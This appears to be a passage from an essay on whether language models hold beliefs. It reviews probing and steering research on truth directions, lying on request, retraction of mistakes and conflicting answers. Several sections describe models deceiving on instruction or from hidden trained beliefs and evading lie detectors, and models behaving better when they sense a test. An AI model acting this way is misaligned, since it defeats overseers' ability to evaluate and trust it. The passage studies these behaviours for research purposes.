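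Language models produce only text, but that text can do more than make statements. If a model writes the code that controls an oven, a number in the code sets the temperature and affects whether the cake burns. Slocum and colleagues' practical tasks are a good start on testing this kind of behaviour, although another model judged most of the results by reading them.

A better test would be to ask the trained model to burn the cake on purpose by setting the oven slightly too hot. A model with only a habit of giving 450°F as the baking temperature might choose 450°F again, or 400°F if it relied on what it knew before the training. A model that believed 450°F was normal should choose a higher temperature. The experimenter could then patch in the original model's activations for the baking temperature and check whether the settings for a good cake and a burnt one both fall. If both did, the model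 would be using one state for two opposite goals, which neither a lookup table nor the rat's disposition could do.

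## When a model's words and its internal state disagree, which one is the belief?

A language model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", yet correctly give her birthplace as Chicago in a new conversation. A model instructed to lie also gives answers that contradict information it holds, and a model may behave as if someone is testing it without mentioning a test.

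The lying model is the easiest case to judge. Its words don't express its belief, because it has to use the true answer to avoid giving it. The Clinton example probably involves two beliefs that the model has failed to connect, one of them dormant, rather than a conflict over one belief.

Much of the evidence comes from directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones, and researchers disagree about what these directions represent.

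### Finding a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They first used patching to find where a model might represent whether a statement is true. They gave the model a few labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to label as true or false. During this run, they copied in activations from another run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Patching affected the model's answer at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the point where the model answers. They focused on the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but hasn't yet answered.

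Researchers have computed a truth direction by subtracting a model's average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. They compared this direction with the one an ordinary linear probe learns. The two can differ even when both classify statements equally well.

For example, suppose that truth affects only the first of two activations, adding 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. An unrelated feature, such as the statement's length, adds a varying amount *s* to both. A true statement then gives (1 + *s*, *s*) and a false one gives (−1 + *s*, *s*). The difference between the averages is (2, 0), which is exactly the effect of truth. The best probe instead has direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first cancels *s*. Adding (1, −1) to a false statement's activations changes the probe's output to "true", but raises the first activation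 by only 1 instead of 2.

Marks and Tegmark then steered LLaMA-2-13B along both kinds of direction while it judged statements about what Spanish words mean. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labelled true ones, or labelled true statements "false" as confidently as it labelled false ones.

| Source of the direction | Probe: false to true | Probe: true to false | Averages: false to true | Averages: true to false |
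|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus their negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text, with no facts | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction learned from cities could therefore reverse judgements about Spanish, which suggests that the model handles the two subjects similarly. But in the last row, a direction for how *likely* a text is, learned without any true or false statements, also had a large effect, so steering is weak evidence about what a direction means.

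Negated sentences give better evidence that the model represents truth and likelihood differently. The most likely way to finish "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. Probes for likelihood did worse than guessing on sentences where likelihood and truth conflict in this way, while probes trained on true and false statements generally transferred well in the larger models.

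### Truth, or something that goes with it?

Earlier truth probes had failed on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one such probe for LLaMA 30B. The probe classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific statements correctly, but only 37 to 41 percent of their negations. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to its training data raised its accuracy on the negations to only 53 to 60 percent. They also tried a method that trains a probe without labels, by finding a score that is high for a sentence when it is low for its negation. This probe mostly learned to detect negation, and its accuracy was 50 to 57 percent.

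Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained such failures in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth occupies two dimensions in several models, roughly as follows:

activations ≈ average for the topic + *t* × *G* + *t* × *n* × *P*

Here *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *n* is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. *G* is a general truth direction, while *P* is a direction whose contribution changes sign when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on plain statements learns something like *G* + *P*, but in negated statements truth lies along *G* − *P*. If *G* and *P* are at right angles and *P* is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both kinds of sentence lets researchers separate *G* from *P*.

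This helps with negation, but it doesn't answer Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection that a probe trained on settled questions may detect something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not detect what the model itself believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person can forecast the market accurately by reversing whatever the uncle says. The reversed forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own bad forecasts.

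Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a probe for correct answers instead tracks which answer the model favours, meaning the answer with the highest total probability over all the ways of giving it. They trained probes on pairs of *wrong* answers to science questions, labelled only by which of the two the model favoured. In Qwen2.5-7B, these probes picked the right answer to new questions 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for choosing the answer whose words were most probable on average.

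They also built a steering vector for Gemma-3-4B by subtracting activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. The vector gave a larger boost to whichever answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong.

A probe that follows the model's own opinion, even when that opinion is mistaken, is in one way what we should want from a measure of belief. But such a probe is poor evidence that a model privately disagrees with what it says, because the probe may mostly reflect what the model was inclined to say anyway.

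### True according to what?

Truth directions also respond to the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, told models they were looking at a picture of four children playing in water, then used probes to test whether the models represented "The children are wet" as true. There was no picture, so only the description could make the statement true.

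The probes generally responded to such descriptions, as they should. But they often also responded to irrelevant context, such as unrelated sentences and strings of random characters. When Schouten and colleagues moved a description's activations along a truth direction, the probe's reading for the later statement moved too. This suggests that the directions play some part in the model's inferences and don't just record the results.

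In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a model would develop such a direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict the words that followed. If an encyclopedia article has been accurate so far, for example, its next claim is probably accurate too.

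A direction with this origin would depend on context, because the model uses it to predict what *this* text will say. The reading for "The children are wet" is then closer to "true in this description" than to a belief about the world. Similarly, the model that read about Anna's cup could answer "red" without believing that a real cup existed.

### What changes when a model lies on request?

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked seven models to label statements "True" or "False" under a neutral instruction, an instruction to be honest and an instruction to answer incorrectly. Under the neutral instruction, Llama-3.1-8B labeled about 97 percent of simple statements correctly. When told to answer incorrectly, it labeled about 10 percent correctly. Given that same instruction, Mistral-7B still labeled 92 percent correctly,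 and Gemma-2-2B scored close to 50 percent, as it would if its answers didn't depend on the statements.

We can tell from Llama's score of 10 percent, without looking inside the model, that information about which statements are true is active while it lies. A model that had stopped using that information would score about 50 percent, so Llama has to be using it to get nine out of ten wrong.

Long and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to examine Llama and Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, the instruction to lie sharply changed which features were active between layers 10 and 16, whereas the honest and neutral instructions produced nearly the same features throughout. A few features turned almost completely on or off depending on the instruction. One in layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, and one in layer 32 responded strongly to the dishonest one. These features may represent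 a plan to deceive, or they may only respond to words like "dishonest" in the prompt.

For statements about cities, Llama's activations still formed separate clusters for true and false statements under all three instructions. Linear probes could also predict the models' answers under each instruction, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the fact and reverses the answer later.

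The probes don't establish this. For each instruction, Long and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict the instructed answer. When a model reliably lies, the answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe could succeed by tracking either one. A better test would be to train the probe under the neutral instruction and apply it to the lying model. A probe that tracks the truth should still classify "Tokyo is in Japan" as true, while one that tracks the coming answer should classify it as false.

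Long and colleagues also note that they ran no causal tests. While the model is lying, an experimenter could patch its state for a true statement into its processing of a false one. The model would normally call the false statement "True", but after the patch it should say "False". Tiwari and colleagues' removals changed some answers from a model under a similar instruction, which suggests that the patch could change the answer too.

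Lying on request may also be unusually easy to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked that these beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. When models were simply prompted to lie, detectors based on activations or word probabilities worked better on more capable models. These detectors did much worse on the trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had kept only models whose reasoning clearly showed their beliefs.

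In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models could also reliably deceive without saying anything false. A probe that detects only falsehood would miss this kind of deception.

### Why doesn't the model take its answer back?

The Clinton example comes from *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025), a study of retraction. Retraction means that a model immediately follows its answer with an unprompted statement that the answer was wrong.

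The researchers needed mistakes that the model could identify as wrong. They asked each model to name people with a certain profession and birthplace, or a child of a named parent, and collected the wrong answers. Then they asked about the facts separately, with questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it. Finally, they put the wrong answer back after the original question and let the model continue writing.

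The models rarely retracted their answers. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26 percent of its wrong answers about professions and birthplaces, and 15 percent of those about parents. The rates for two other models of similar size ranged from 1.5 to 13 percent. When a model did retract an answer, the answer was usually wrong. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, retracted 53 percent of its wrong answers about professions and birthplaces.

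Yang and Jia tested one possible explanation, that the models register the mistake but don't mention it. They trained linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on three unrelated sets of questions, then applied them just after the model's own answer. The probes predicted poorly whether that answer was right, but much better whether the model would retract it, although they weren't trained to predict retraction. When the model stood by "Hillary Clinton", the probe typically classified the answer as correct. Yang and Jia call the probe's output the model's momentary belief.

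The probe seems to measure more than uncertainty. Yang and Jia tried three measures of uncertainty, including how often the model gave the same answer in five attempts. Each ranked a retracted answer as more uncertain than an unretracted one only 51 to 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. These findings also count somewhat against the idea that the probe measures which answer the model favours. But five attempts give only a rough estimate of that, and a prompt like "Name a politician born in New York City" has many right answers.

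Yang and Jia then steered the models along the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers. They did this only at the last token of the answer. Steering towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70 percent of all answers, and steering towards "right" reduced retraction to almost zero.

Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. Llama normally stopped straight after its answer 74 percent of the time on the questions about birthplaces. Steering towards "wrong" reduced this to 0.2 percent, and the model often went on to mention where the person was born. To separate this from other effects, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue:

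| Llama-3.1-8B, professions and birthplaces | Wrong answers retracted (%) | Retractions that were justified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26 | 90 |
| With "is" added | 57 | 83 |
| With "is", steered towards "wrong" | 97 | 50 |
| With "is", steered towards "right" | 32 | 98 |
| Fine-tuned to retract, no steering | 85 | 78 |

Steering still had an effect when the model couldn't stop. Patching showed that steering worked mainly by changing the information that attention heads carried forward from the answer, and much less by changing how strongly they attended to the answer.

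The third row shows that steering did not make the model use what it knew about birthplaces. Only half of its retractions were justified, and the test had about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the model must have been retracting nearly every answer. Its momentary state controlled retraction whether or not its stored facts supported retracting.

The steering was also quite strong. In Llama, Yang and Jia added 1.2 times the average difference at each of nine layers. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so the total may lie outside the normal range. The steering result alone would show only that the state can control retraction. But the probe also predicted retraction in ordinary runs, which makes it much more plausible that the state was active without steering.

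Meanwhile, Clinton's birthplace didn't lead the model to correct its answer. The second row suggests that the birthplace was often unevoked, rather than evoked but unused. Adding the word "is" more than doubled the retractions, presumably because a sentence beginning "Hillary Clinton is" often leads to biographical details, and writing them brings the birthplace into the activations. Adding "is" didn't help with the questions about parents, perhaps because such sentences seldom mention a person's parents. A probe for the birthplace at the end of the answer would test this more directly.

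After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to state whether its answers were correct, it retracted far more of its mistakes, and the original probe tracked correctness better. The original steering vectors still worked, so the same state seems to control retraction in the fine-tuned model, and that state now reflects more of the model's knowledge.

### Paris against New York

Two answers can also compete while a model reasons. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that contained a false claim. In one prompt, they wrote that, according to the BBC, New York is the capital of France, and then asked what the capital of France is. They used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false claim.

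To measure each answer's strength, they took activations from the model's reasoning and inserted them into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of "x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted that activation as containing Paris. The measure is:

dominance = share of activations that yield "Paris" − share that yield "New York"

A positive number means that the true answer dominates. The medians for their factual questions were:

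| What the prompt contained | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to defer to the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The model's final answer was usually the dominant one. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also added activations containing the losing answer back into the reasoning. This shifted the scores of the two final answers in the expected direction in 67 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance, but didn't necessarily change the answer.

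They define a belief as any representation of a concept that emerges in response to the input, which is much too broad to separate believing from considering. A model that writes "The user says New York, but that can't be right" represents New York while rejecting the claim. Averaging over a whole response reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One could check by adding activations from a passage that firmly denies that New York is the capital. If these also raise the score for "New York", the experiment is measuring how prominent the name is rather than whether the model believes the claim.

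### Acting on something unsaid

In all these cases, the model's output addresses the subject. But a model may also represent that it is being tested, and behave better as a result, without mentioning the test in its output.

Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers found internal representations related to fake or suspicious situations and suppressed them while the model took safety tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This suggests that the representations had been affecting its behaviour, but suppressing suspicion might also make a model less careful in general.

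Tim Hua and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in another 2025 study by using a harmless behaviour. They trained a model to add type hints, which are labels for the kinds of data a program uses, when it was being tested but not in ordinary use. They then added a steering vector that weakened the model's representation of being tested, and the model wrote code as if it were in ordinary use even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had computed the vector from the model as it was before this training, so they couldn't have fitted it to the type hints.

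Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened an unspoken representation instead. They showed Gemma 30 questions, each labeled from 1 to 3 by how strongly the model had represented one of the candidate answers, without explaining the labels. Gemma then had to label new questions. On the factual questions, it was right 42 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. When the researchers added activations containing the false answer, without changing the text, the share of 3s for that answer rose from 17 to 47 percent. They take this as evidence that the model can monitor its own states. But the added activations may have had the same effect as mentioning the false answer in the question, which would require no monitoring.

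A model's representation that it is being tested would be closer to a belief than the disposition of Evans's rat is if its effect depended on the model's goal. It should make the model behave better when the goal is to look safe, and perform worse when the model has a reason to fail the test.

### Three ways to assign the belief

One view is that the internal state is always the belief and the words are only evidence of it. This works well for the model that lies on request, because its information about the truth explains both its honest answers and its false ones. It also fits the model that acts as if it is being tested but doesn't say so. But a model has many internal states, and the view is incomplete without a way to tell which of them is the belief. A truth probe's reading isn't enough to identify it, since the reading may reflect the surrounding text or the answer the model was about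 to give.

Another view is that a chatbot plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, and that the character's beliefs are the ones it expresses. This view helps users predict what the chatbot will say. But not everything the character says is a belief, because the character may be a liar, or may be deferring to a user who insists that New York is the capital of France. To find out what the character believes, we would have to look at what else it does, which makes this view a form of interpretationism. The Clinton example is also a problem for this view, since the same assistant implies in one conversation that she was born in New York and says in another that she was born in Chicago.

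The remaining view is that a model often has no single belief, and different states govern different tasks. This view best describes the model with the implanted law of gravity, which used the law to solve problems but called it false when asked to criticise it. But the view can be made to fit any result after the fact. To make it useful, researchers have to specify in advance which state will govern which task, as Yang and Jia did when they used a probe trained on other questions to predict retraction.

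The Clinton case may not need this view, because the two states have different contents. One represents that Clinton was born in Chicago, and the other that "Hillary Clinton" is a correct answer to the question. A person could easily believe both until someone pointed out the conflict, as Lewis did with Nassau Street and the railway. If the momentary state is a belief, the model has two beliefs, and only the one about the answer is affecting what it does next. Ramsey and colleagues thought this was impossible in a network with shared weights.
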